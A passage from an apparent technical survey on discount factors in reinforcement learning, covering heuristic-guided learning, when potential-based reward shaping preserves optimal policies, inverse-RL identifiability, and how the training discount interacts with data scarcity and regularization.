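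In general, the trainer repeats the process, evaluating each new policy and using its value for the next round. Efroni and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest remaining loss by at most (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.75 and γ′ = 0.9, this bound is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the usual one-step policy improvement. Raising γ towards γ′ reduces the number of rounds needed but makes each one harder to solve. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) build on the same equivalence between looking further ahead and solving a task with a lower discount factor and a modified reward.

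### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) allows the value to be any guess h, called a heuristic, which might come from an engineer's knowledge of the task or from old data. Its method, HuRL, trains at a discount factor γ below the intended γ′ and adds (γ′ − γ)h(s′) to each reward. Over the course of training, HuRL raises γ to γ′, so the added term shrinks to zero.

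Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss under γ′ into regret, which comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving it instead of the original task. Lowering γ makes the task easier to learn, which tends to reduce regret, but it also makes the agent rely more on the guess h. If h is the optimal value function, the bias is zero at every γ. Adding the same constant to h in every state changes nothing, so h only needs to get the differences between states right. If the task can end, those states include the one the agent is in after the end.

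If h is within ε of the optimal values, after the best such shift, their bound on the bias is

[(1 − γ)/(1 − γ′)]² · ε

which is 100ε for an agent that trains at 0.9 when the intended discount factor is 0.99. A direct argument gives a tighter limit for an agent that solves the modified task exactly. The error changes each reward by at most (γ′ − γ)ε, so it can mislead the agent by at most 2(γ′ − γ)ε/(1 − γ) in the modified task. Multiplying by the factor (1−γ)/(1−γ′) from before gives a loss of at most

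2(γ′ − γ)ε/(1 − γ′)

under γ′, or 18ε for the same two discount factors. Unlike the published bound, this one goes to zero as γ approaches γ′.

The running example reaches this limit. Suppose the agent trains with a discount factor of 0.75 when the intended one is 0.9, and h is correct everywhere except at home, where it is too high. Once the error exceeds about 5.14, staying at home becomes optimal in the modified task, and the agent loses 7.71. At that threshold, shifting h down by half the error leaves ε at about 2.57, so the limit of 3ε is also 7.71.

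Setting h too low at home would do no harm, because an agent that leaves never comes back. Cheng and colleagues show more generally that it helps if the guess is pessimistic in a consistent way. They call h improvable if, in every state, some action gives an immediate reward plus a discounted guess for the next state that is at least as high as the guess for the current state. The value function of any policy is improvable. If h is improvable, the bias depends only on how far h underestimates the values of the states that an optimal policy visits. The bias can still be large. A guess of zero everywhere is improvable when rewards are never negative, but using it is the same as lowering the discount factor, and at 0.75 the agent stays at home.

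A heuristic h can work well even if it comes from a poor policy. Cheng and colleagues use a row of ten states in which the optimal agent at γ′ = 0.9 always moves right. Halving the discount factor without a heuristic makes the agent short-sighted. Using the value of a random policy as h restores the optimal behaviour, but using the value of the short-sighted policy does not. This is true even though the random policy earns less from the starting state. The random policy's values rise and fall along the row in much the same way as the optimal ones.

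They also tested HuRL on five simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds each. In a reaching task that gave no reward for getting closer to the target, they used a heuristic based on distance, and the agent learned much faster than one without it. In the other four tasks, they estimated h from the recorded returns of earlier agents. HuRL generally sped up learning in these tasks, but the gain was minor in HalfCheetah, and in Swimmer the agent may have settled on a worse policy. Raising γ back to γ′ removes the bias from the objective but does not guarantee that the agent will escape a poor policy.

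Lowering the discount factor with h = 0 brought no improvement over an agent that was also first trained to imitate the old data, so the guess mattered. The shorter horizon also mattered, at least in Hopper, where performance fell when the training discount factor rose above 98% of the intended one. Cheng and colleagues first tuned the ordinary algorithm's learning rates and discount factor, then tuned HuRL's two extra settings for each task, which may have given HuRL some advantage.

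*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more. Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues point out that Cheng and colleagues' analysis no longer holds there, because the agent may learn to visit states missing from the data, where no recorded experience supports the guess and no new experience will correct it.

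Their method, HUBL, edits the dataset before training. For each recorded step, it sets h to the discounted return that followed, adds part of h to the reward, and lowers the discount factor for that step to match. Two of its three versions rely more on h in trajectories with higher returns, where the recorded behaviour was presumably closer to optimal, although in a task with a lot of randomness some high returns will be due to luck. If a trajectory ended only because of a time limit, HUBL adds an estimate of the return that would have followed. Over 27 standard datasets, it improved four existing algorithms by 9% on average, and by more than 50% on some datasets where the original algorithm did poorly. Geng and colleagues also find that lowering the discount factor without adding a heuristic can make an offline agent too pessimistic and hurt its performance.

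## Why the potential-based shaping guarantee does not apply

To speed up learning, trainers often add rewards to a task, such as a small bonus for every step towards a goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent on a bicycle a bonus for progress towards its goal, but it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that bonuses of one particular form never change which policies are optimal.

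The potential-based shaping guarantee does not cover a change of discount factor, even though the previous section rewrote such a change as an added reward. Changing γ can even make shaping that was safe under the old γ alter the optimal policy.

### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number. Usually the number is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the trainer adds

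F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The theorem holds for any bounded Φ and any γ below 1, in a task that never ends. The optimal policies with F are exactly those without it.

To prove this, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

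γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first part goes to zero, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The ordering of the policies therefore stays the same, including the order of the bad ones.

In the running example at γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is 5 at the far place and 0 elsewhere. The last step of the walk then earns an extra 4.5, which is worth 2.95 at the start. But each step spent at the far place now reduces the reward by 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and together these reductions are worth −2.95 at the start. The two effects cancel, so leaving home is still worth 17.71.

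Shaping can still change how fast the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result for Q-learning with a table. An agent with shaping learns in the same way as an unshaped agent whose table starts at Φ(s) instead of 0, as long as both choose actions only by comparing values within a state. A good potential acts like a good first guess, and even a bad one does not change the values the agent is trying to learn.

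### Why no other form is safe in every task

The 1999 paper also proves that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

Suppose an agent can get from one state to another by two routes of equal length, and the added rewards are worth 1 more on route A than on route B. Potential-based shaping could not produce this difference, because its total depends only on the two end states and the number of steps. If the original reward is 0.5 higher on route B, that route is better for the original task, but an agent with the added rewards takes route A. Any addition that favours one route in this way makes the agent choose the worse route in some task.

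Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this unsafe kind. They trained agents with PPO to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The bonus rewarded each step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no matching deduction for moving away. Moving back and forth between two cells therefore earned a discounted return of about 2, similar to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs learned the task. When the researchers used the same distances in a potential, 17 of 20 runs reached a success rate of at least 10%.

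An addition that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that, for known transition probabilities and γ, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other: potential-based shaping with that γ, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. The shaping operation depends on γ, so the set of safe changes is different at every discount factor.

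### The same discount factor in both tasks

The theorem compares a task with reward R to a task with reward R + F. Both tasks have the same discount factor γ, which also appears in the formula for F. Changing γ to γ′ changes the objective but leaves the reward as R, so there is no added reward to which the theorem could apply.

In the running example, staying at home is optimal at γ = 0.75 and leaving is optimal at γ = 0.9. The theorem guarantees that each policy remains optimal at its own discount factor under every potential, but not that the optimal policy is the same at both discount factors.

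For the same reason, a trainer cannot use shaping to make up for a discount factor that is too low. Suppose the trainer keeps γ at 0.75 but uses the optimal values for γ = 0.9 as the potential, which seems as informative as a potential could be. Shaping lowers the value of staying from 4 to −13.71 and the value of walking from 2.85 to −14.87. The value of staying is still 1.15 higher, so the agent never leaves.

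The value-dependent term from the previous section, (γ′ − γ)V(s′), does make this agent leave, so it cannot be a potential difference. The general reason is easiest to see when moves are deterministic. Suppose states x and y can both lead to z. The value-dependent term depends only on z, so it is the same for both moves. A potential difference would be γΦ(z) − Φ(x) for one move and γΦ(z) − Φ(y) for the other, and these are equal only if Φ(x) = Φ(y). The term can therefore be a potential difference only if every two states that share a successor have the same potential.

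On a grid where the agent can also stand still, every pair of neighbouring cells would have to have the same potential, since the agent can reach a cell from next door or by staying in it. The potential would then be the same everywhere, and the added term would be the same for every move. That is only possible if V is the same in every state, and Feinberg and He showed that the discount factor makes no difference in that case.

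In the running example, the value-dependent term adds 10.63 to the value of staying forever and 14.87 to the value of leaving. Potential-based shaping would have changed both values by the same amount.

### Shaping with a mismatched discount factor

The cancellation in the proof works only if the γ in the shaping formula is also the γ that the agent uses to discount. Let γ_s be the discount factor in the shaping formula and γ the one used in training. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

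γ_sΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping at γ, so it does not change the optimal policy. The rest is an extra reward term at every step, proportional to the potential of the state the agent enters. For states with positive potential, this term rewards the agent if γ_s is higher than γ and penalizes it if γ_s is lower.

Suppose an agent trains at γ = 0.99 and can either wait where it is or step to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The potential is 10 in the waiting state and 0 at the goal.

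| Shaping | Reward for each step of waiting | Waiting forever | Finishing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| γ_s = 0.99 | −0.1 | −10 | −9 |
| γ_s = 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

When the discount factors match, finishing is better than waiting by 1, just as it is without shaping. With γ_s = 1, the agent loses 10 when it gives up the high potential and has no penalty for keeping it, so it waits forever. Compared with matched shaping, waiting gives an extra 0.1 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless future.

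A much smaller mismatch also makes waiting optimal, as long as γ_s exceeds 0.991 (an effective horizon of 111 steps instead of 100).

Setting γ_s = 1 means adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the change in potential. This is an easy mistake because it looks like the natural way to reward progress. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that this version lacks the general guarantee in a discounted task. Its proof of the theorem treats the task as a linear program whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The shaping terms cancel because the program's constraints contain the same γ as the shaping formula. With a different γ_s, they leave a remainder that depends on the agent's choices.

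The opposite mismatch can arise when a trainer raises γ to make an agent more patient but doesn't update the shaping. Suppose an agent can work forever for a reward of 0.05 per step or quit immediately for a reward of 1. The potential is 10 while it works and 0 after it quits. Without shaping, working forever has a discounted return of 5 at γ = 0.99 and 50 at γ = 0.999, so the agent should work in both cases. But if the shaping still uses 0.99 when γ is 0.999, each step of work earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. Working forever then has a return of −50 and quitting has a return of 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent quits.

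This mismatch is easy to create if the shaping is part of the environment's code and γ is a setting of the learning algorithm. It can also arise when the trainer raises γ during training, as HuRL does, while a replay buffer still holds shaped rewards calculated with the old value. Bahrpeyma describes a similar problem with potentials that change during training. If a stored step combines the old potential of the state the agent left with a new potential for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel along the path. Recalculating both with the current potential restores proper shaping, at least until the next update. Similarly, after a change of γ, recalculating the stored shaping rewards with the new value removes the mismatch.

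The surplus also matters when people judge a shaped agent by its undiscounted total reward, because this sets γ to 1 in the formula above. In the experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, one potential was minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. With γ_s = 0.99, each step adds a surplus of 0.01 times the agent's distance from the goal, measured as a fraction of its starting distance. An agent that stays as far away as it started collects a surplus of 3.24 over the full 324 steps of an episode, compared with about 0.1 for an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps.

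In one setting with this potential, where the agents saw only a 5 × 5 area, three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal. Episodes that ran out of time in these runs collected totals of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. The agents seemed to have learned to collect the surplus, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones, which turned the surplus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the surplus alone does not explain the failures, and the cause remains unknown. They had trained at γ = 0.99, the same value as in the shaping formula, so the surplus was in the undiscounted total but not in the discounted objective.

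### Equivalent at one discount factor, opposite at another

The surplus also explains the earlier inverse reinforcement learning result that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour at one discount factor but have different optimal policies at another. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC to measure how different such reward functions can be.

The STARC distance compares two reward functions for given transition probabilities and a given γ. It removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, in three steps:

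1. For each reward function, take all the versions that potential-based shaping and moving reward between an action's outcomes can produce, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length, treating the rewards as a list of numbers.
2. Divide that version by its length, so that the overall scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

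If the agent's actions affect where it goes, then for any two different discount factors, even nearly equal ones, two reward functions can be equivalent under the first and a distance of 1 apart under the second.

To see how, take any reward function R and add shaping for γ₁ with the potential kΦ, where k can be any positive or negative number. At γ₁, every choice of k gives the same policy ordering. At γ₂, by the formula for the surplus, the new reward function is equivalent to

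R + k(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

If k is large enough, the second term outweighs R, and the agent's preferences depend almost entirely on the potential of the states it visits. Changing the sign of k reverses whether it prefers high or low potentials. The reward functions with k and −k therefore rank policies in nearly opposite orders at γ₂, though they rank them identically at γ₁. Moving the discount factors closer together does not prevent this, because a larger k makes up for the smaller gap.

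If an observer assumes the wrong discount factor, no guarantee can put the inferred reward function at a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds whichever discount factor is used to measure the distance. When that discount factor is not the agent's own, the bound holds because two reward functions a distance of 1 apart can explain the same behaviour, and no single reward function is less than 0.5 from both. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as very large, with the reward functions nearly at right angles, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while a right angle gives a distance of 0.71.

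Some wrong assumptions do less damage than a wrong discount factor. One common model of behaviour assumes that agents choose better actions more often, and its temperature controls how random their choices are. An observer who assumes the wrong temperature still recovers the correct policy ordering. Discount factors are a more serious problem because they are hard to know. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and it can be difficult to infer γ from a policy.

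*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose discount weights need not shrink by a constant factor at each step. If these weights differ from γ^t within fewer steps than there are states, two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in such an agent but have different optimal policies under ordinary discounting at γ. The proof again relies on making part of the reward large enough.

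### How large the potential has to be

These are worst-case results over all potentials, and the worst cases involve very large potentials. In the waiting example, a mismatch of δ between the two discount factors changes the optimal policy only if the potential of the waiting state exceeds 0.01/δ. That threshold is 10 for a mismatch of 0.001 and 1,000 for a mismatch of 0.00001. The most the agent can earn in this task is 1, so a trainer who uses the potential as an estimate of value would have no reason to choose such a large number.

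A limit on the potential therefore limits the damage. If the highest and lowest values of Φ differ by B, counting the value at any final state, an agent that optimizes the mismatched reward perfectly loses at most

|γ_s − γ| · B / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for the original reward. At γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of 0.001, that is a tenth of B. The waiting example reaches this limit exactly at its threshold. The factor 1/(1 − γ) means that the same mismatch does more harm at high discount factors. At γ = 0.999, a mismatch of 0.001 can cost the whole of B.

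Skalse and Abate similarly suggest ruling out some reward functions in advance for inverse reinforcement learning. An observer might know, for example, that the reward depends only on a few features of the state. If the remaining reward functions include no pairs that agree at one discount factor and conflict at another, the negative result no longer applies. But the remaining functions must include the true one, which the observer does not know. Skalse and Abate also suggest asking only for a reward function that is probably close to the true one, which would give less weight to extreme cases.

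### Inferring a reward from two discount factors

Because behaviour depends on γ, observing an agent at more than one discount factor gives more information about its reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two discount factors can be enough to determine the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward.

Their result is for agents that choose at random but favour better actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ sets the amount of randomness and Q includes a bonus for future randomness. An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less, because an observer cannot tell how close the other actions came. For a randomizing agent with policy π, the reward function must have the form

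f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v is the agent's value function. The observer can see π but not v, and every possible v gives a reward function that fits. In a task with n states, the observer is therefore missing n numbers. All the reward functions that fit differ from one another by potential-based shaping, at least in expectation over the next state.

Now suppose a second agent has the same reward function and a different discount factor γ̃. Any change to the reward function that fits both agents must be a potential difference at both discount factors. A task with two rooms shows how strict this is. From either room, the agent can stay or move to the other. Let w be the potential that produces the change at γ, and w̃ the one that produces it at γ̃. Then for every pair of rooms s and s′,

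w(s) − γw(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃w̃(s′)

Let D be the difference in w between the rooms, and D̃ the difference in w̃. Comparing two moves that end in the same room gives D = D̃. Comparing two moves that start in the same room gives γD = γ̃D̃. Since γ and γ̃ differ, both equations hold only if D = 0. The potential is then the same in both rooms, so the only uncertainty left is a constant added to every reward.

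Cao and colleagues call a pair of tasks value-distinguishing when this argument succeeds, which requires actions with sufficiently varied effects. The argument fails in the running example because the agent has a choice only at home, so its behaviour along the path provides no information. The seven possible moves give only seven equations for the twelve unknown potentials.

The method also needs accurate data. In the two-room task, computing D requires dividing by γ − γ̃, so with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, any error in the estimated policies grows about a hundredfold. The answer is much more reliable when the two discount factors are far apart. The observer must also know both discount factors, λ, and the transition probabilities.

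Behaviour under a fixed horizon can provide the same kind of information. If the reward function does not change with time, an agent's choices with one step left, two steps left and so on all depend on the same rewards in different combinations. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. They assume γ is above 0 and the observer knows any reward given at the end. In the running example, the far place is five steps from home, so a horizon of six steps is enough. The observer sees the agent's odds of leaving home at six times, and each gives one more equation.

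### When the episode ends

The shaping proof also requires that the task never ends, or that the potential Φ is zero in the state where it ends. If an episode stops after T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Because γ^T has not shrunk to zero, this sum depends on the agent's final state, which depends on its policy.

In the running example with a limit of seven steps and no discounting, staying at home earns 7 and walking earns 6. Suppose the trainer adds shaping with a potential of 2 at the far place and 0 at home. An agent that walks is at the far place when the episode ends, so it keeps the 2 and earns 8 in total. The optimal policy changes from staying to walking, even though the shaping uses the correct γ.

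Grześ gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

His remedy is to count the potential as zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end. This cancels the potential the agent had built up, so the total discounted shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) for every path. The state where an episode ends keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it without the episode ending.

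In earlier work, Grześ proposed leaving out the last shaping reward instead. This does not solve the problem, because the sum stops one step sooner and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state. Giving every final state the same non-zero potential C works without discounting, because it changes the total by C however the episode ends. With discounting, it changes the total by γ^T C. If C is positive, this term is larger for shorter episodes, which gives the agent a reason to finish early.

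Adding a constant bonus c to every reward is a special case of shaping, in which every state has a potential of −c/(1−γ). For a bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. The bonus doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, but if an episode can end after T steps, its return includes an extra term of −100γ^T, a penalty that is largest for short episodes. This is why the survival bonuses described earlier can make an agent avoid finishing. Under the zero-potential rule, the bonus on the final step would have to be 100 instead of 1, to make up for the bonuses the agent loses by finishing.

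Grześ's rule is right when nothing after the last step counts. If the time limit exists only to make training easier and the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, the trainer should keep the usual potential there. Shaping lowers the agent's estimate of that state's value by Φ(s_T), which, once discounted, cancels the remainder γ^T Φ(s_T). Setting the potential to zero, as Grześ's rule does, would leave an error of the same size in the other direction.

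The remainder matters more when γ is higher or the time limit is shorter. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential when time ran out. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the remainder was at most about 4% of the largest potential. At γ = 0.999 with the same limit, it would be up to 72%. A trainer who raises γ and updates the shaping formula to match can therefore still change the optimal policy, because most of the sum's discount weight now falls after the time limit.

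The experiments also show a side effect of the zero-potential rule. Both main potentials were negative everywhere except at the end, so any step that ended the episode, including a step into the lava, earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 and the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an untrained agent hasn't learned what it loses by dying. With a 7 × 7 view, agents with this potential died in 53% of episodes during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

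## What happens when trained agents are given different discount factors

Changing γ changes both which policy is optimal and how easily a learning algorithm finds a good one. In the running example, an agent that stays at home has learned its task perfectly if it was trained at γ = 0.75, but has failed to learn if it was trained at γ = 0.9, perhaps because it never tried the path. Both agents earn a reward of 1 per step, so we can't tell these cases apart by score.

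If every value is measured at the evaluation discount, the loss from training at γ splits into two parts:

total loss = [V(best policy) − V(optimal policy for γ)] + [V(optimal policy for γ) − V(learned policy)]

The first bracket is the loss from training for a different objective, which more data cannot remove. The second is the loss from imperfect learning. With an evaluation discount of 0.9, both agents lose 7.71, but the first agent's loss is entirely in the first bracket and the second agent's is entirely in the second. Most experiments measure only the sum of the two brackets.

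### Routes past a windy cliff

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) measures the two effects separately. The task is a large grid in which the start and the goal are 20 cells apart on the bottom row, and the rest of that row is a cliff. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Falling off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. After every move there is a 0.5% chance that wind pushes the agent down three cells.

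They first computed the optimal policy at each γ by dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equations from a full description of the task and involves no learning. As γ falls from 0.99 to 0.7 to 0.5, the optimal route gets longer and stays farther from the cliff.

A rough calculation from these settings shows why. Crossing right beside the cliff takes 22 steps, with about a 10% chance of a fall. Crossing four rows up takes 28 steps, the same as the route agents learned at γ = 0.99, and a single gust there cannot push the agent off the cliff. The agent can still fall if a second gust hits before it has climbed back, which lowers the expected return by about 0.005 per step, or 0.1 over the whole crossing. Crossing two rows higher would remove most of this danger but add four steps. At γ = 0.99, those steps lower the value of the goal by about 0.3, which outweighs the added safety.

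At γ = 0.7, the goal is worth less than 0.003 to an agent about to cross on the fourth row, 24 steps away. The danger from a gust on the next step alone lowers the agent's expected return by about as much. At γ = 0.5, that danger lowers it by more than a thousand times what the goal is worth. The agent should therefore move farther from the cliff, because the extra delay barely reduces its expected return.

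In the earlier maze with a shortcut that worked 70% of the time, a lower discount factor favoured the risky route. Failure only meant losing the goal, which was already worth little at low γ. On the windy cliff, falling has its own penalty, which can arrive long before the goal. A low discount factor can therefore make an agent either more cautious or more reckless, depending on when the good and bad outcomes arrive.

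Zhou and colleagues then trained Q-learning agents at ten discount factors from 0.3 to 0.99. They counted the training steps until an agent's typical route was at most 1.5 times as long as the optimal route for its own discount factor. Learning speed was almost the same at all ten values. Because the target changed with the discount factor, agents with low discount factors did not count as slow learners just for taking a longer route.

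The result may not carry over to other learners. These agents stored a separate value for every state and action, whereas neural networks can become unstable at high γ. The success threshold was also generous, since a 42-step route counted as a success when the optimal route took 28 steps.

Sending agents back to the start at random during training sped up learning on this task. Unlike the random stopping described earlier, these resets do not lower the effective discount factor, because the algorithm makes no value update for the jump back to the start, so the optimal policy stays the same. Resets cut short long, unproductive wandering, and on a simpler grid they helped information about the goal spread back to the start in fewer episodes. Changing γ on this task changed the optimal route but had little effect on learning speed.

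### Rewards that are farther apart

Samiei and colleagues, who designed the two fork tasks, also trained agents to collect 40 rewards of 1 each on a grid. They placed the rewards in two clusters and varied each cluster's spread from a standard deviation of 1 to 10. For each spread, they tried ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, with each step up roughly doubling the effective horizon.

After 9,900 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds, the best discount factor was 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) for spreads of 1 to 5 and 0.969 (about 32 steps) for spreads of 6 to 10. Higher discount factors also did better when each cluster held fewer rewards, especially if those rewards were widely scattered.

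The best discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969, but these were adjacent values among those tested, so the experiment cannot show whether it rose gradually or jumped. Agents may need more patience when rewards are far apart, but the spread of the rewards also affects how hard each objective is to learn, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

The results at γ = 1 are easier to interpret because the main score, the undiscounted total reward in an episode, is also what training at γ = 1 is supposed to maximize. If an agent trained with a lower γ scores higher, the γ = 1 agent's shortfall must come from how well it learned rather than from a mismatch between its objective and the score.

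One likely difficulty is that the state, at least in the comparison of three tasks, recorded the agent's position and direction but not which rewards it had already collected. The same state can then be worth a lot early in an episode and nothing later. A high γ makes this worse because the value estimates give more weight to distant rewards, which may already have been collected.

In that comparison, effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered rewards. Horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked best for reaching a goal while avoiding lava. A third task offered a large reward for a limited time and smaller rewards in four rooms. The best horizon for that task was 128 steps, though 32 was only slightly worse. An effective horizon of 32 steps would therefore have worked reasonably well for all three tasks.

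### Scarce data and a lower training discount

An agent with little data may do better if it trains with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. Suppose an agent chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1 now, and B, which gives nothing now. Each choice then leads to a different state, which gives the same reward at every step. The agent estimates the difference between the two states' per-step rewards from noisy samples, with a standard error of 0.07.

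The agent multiplies the estimated difference by 99 at γ = 0.99, but by only 9 at γ = 0.9, before comparing it with the immediate reward of 1. The table shows how often it makes the wrong choice, judged at γ = 0.99, if the errors are normally distributed.

| True situation | Training discount | Wrong choices with little data | Wrong choices with 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both places pay the same, so A is better | 0.9 | 6% | 0% |
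| Both places pay the same, so A is better | 0.99 | 44% | 7% |
| B's place pays 0.05 more per step, so B is better | 0.9 | 81% | 100% |
| B's place pays 0.05 more per step, so B is better | 0.99 | 28% | 0% |

In the first situation, a lower γ prevents the agent from reacting to noise. In the second, it also makes the agent ignore a real difference. More data then makes the result worse, because the agent becomes more likely to choose what is optimal at γ = 0.9.

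Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, gave a bound for this trade-off. Their agent estimates a model of the task from n samples of every action in every state, then plans in that model at a training discount γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the evaluation discount is γ_e, the planning loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is

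R · [1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)]

which is the most that a change of discount factor from γ to γ_e can add to any policy's value. The second term covers errors in the model and is proportional to

R / [(1−γ)² · √n]

If the evaluation discount is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90R. The most an agent can earn is 100R. Lowering γ also divides the factor 1/(1−γ)² in the second term by 100. With enough data, the second term is small at any γ, so there is less reason to lower γ and accept a larger first term.

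The second term also depends on how many policies could be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, the rewards alone determine the best action in each state, so there is only one such policy unless actions tie. At higher γ there are more, and errors in the model can lead the planner to the wrong one, much as a flexible statistical model can fit the noise in a small dataset. The bound is too loose for choosing γ in practice, but it explains why the best training discount tends to rise with the amount of data.

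### A low discount factor as regularization

Statisticians often reduce this kind of overfitting by regularization, which means adding a penalty for extreme estimates. Ron Amit and colleagues showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that for several common learning rules, lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding such a penalty. The simplest of these rules, TD(0), changes the estimated value of a state in proportion to the error

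r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Multiplying this by γ_e/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_e/γ)r + γ_eV(s′) − V(s) − [(γ_e − γ)/γ]V(s)

The first three terms are the error at the evaluation discount, with the rewards multiplied by γ_e/γ. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty of λV(s)² would, where λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ). With a matching change in the learning rate, every update is identical. If the evaluation discount is 0.99, training at 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty with λ = 0.05, and training at 0.5 to one with λ = 0.49.

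The penalty applies each time the algorithm updates a state, so it has less effect on states that rarely appear in the data. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that a low γ would help less when the data covered the states unevenly. They tested this on 1,000 random tasks on a 4 × 4 grid, with 400 recorded steps per task, and the results matched the prediction. A lower γ was also more useful when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, since a short record then showed only a small part of the task. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates gave similar gains in these small tasks, and combining it with a lower γ could work better than either alone.

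They also trained simulated robots with the deep learning algorithm TD3, giving each agent at most 200,000 steps of experience. They judged the final policies by undiscounted total reward, averaged over 20 seeds. With the full 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values generally did better, although results varied widely between robots. This supports the idea that the best γ depends on the amount of data, but doesn't provide a rule for predicting the best value.

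The equivalence with regularization doesn't guarantee that lowering γ will improve performance, because a penalty can also remove differences in value that the agent needs. In the HuRL experiments described earlier, for instance, lowering γ alone did not help.

### Why performance can peak below one

Tessler and Mannor trained agents on Hopper, the one-legged robot, at a range of discount factors and measured their total undiscounted reward. Performance peaked at γ of about 0.99. At lower values, the agent gives too little weight to rewards later in the episode. At higher values, the training objective is closer to undiscounted reward, but the learning algorithm becomes less stable.

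Reward tweaking changes the rewards but not the training discount, and it improved performance on this robot. That supports the explanation for the weaker results at discount factors below the peak, where the objective was probably part of the problem. The best discount factor is specific to this robot, algorithm and amount of training, and a more stable algorithm could move it closer to 1.

The similar conflict mentioned earlier, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, arose on OneMax, a test problem in which a genetic algorithm must turn every bit in a string into a 1. The agent adjusts the algorithm's population size during the search. Longer strings take more steps to solve, so more of the reward comes late and a high γ matters more.

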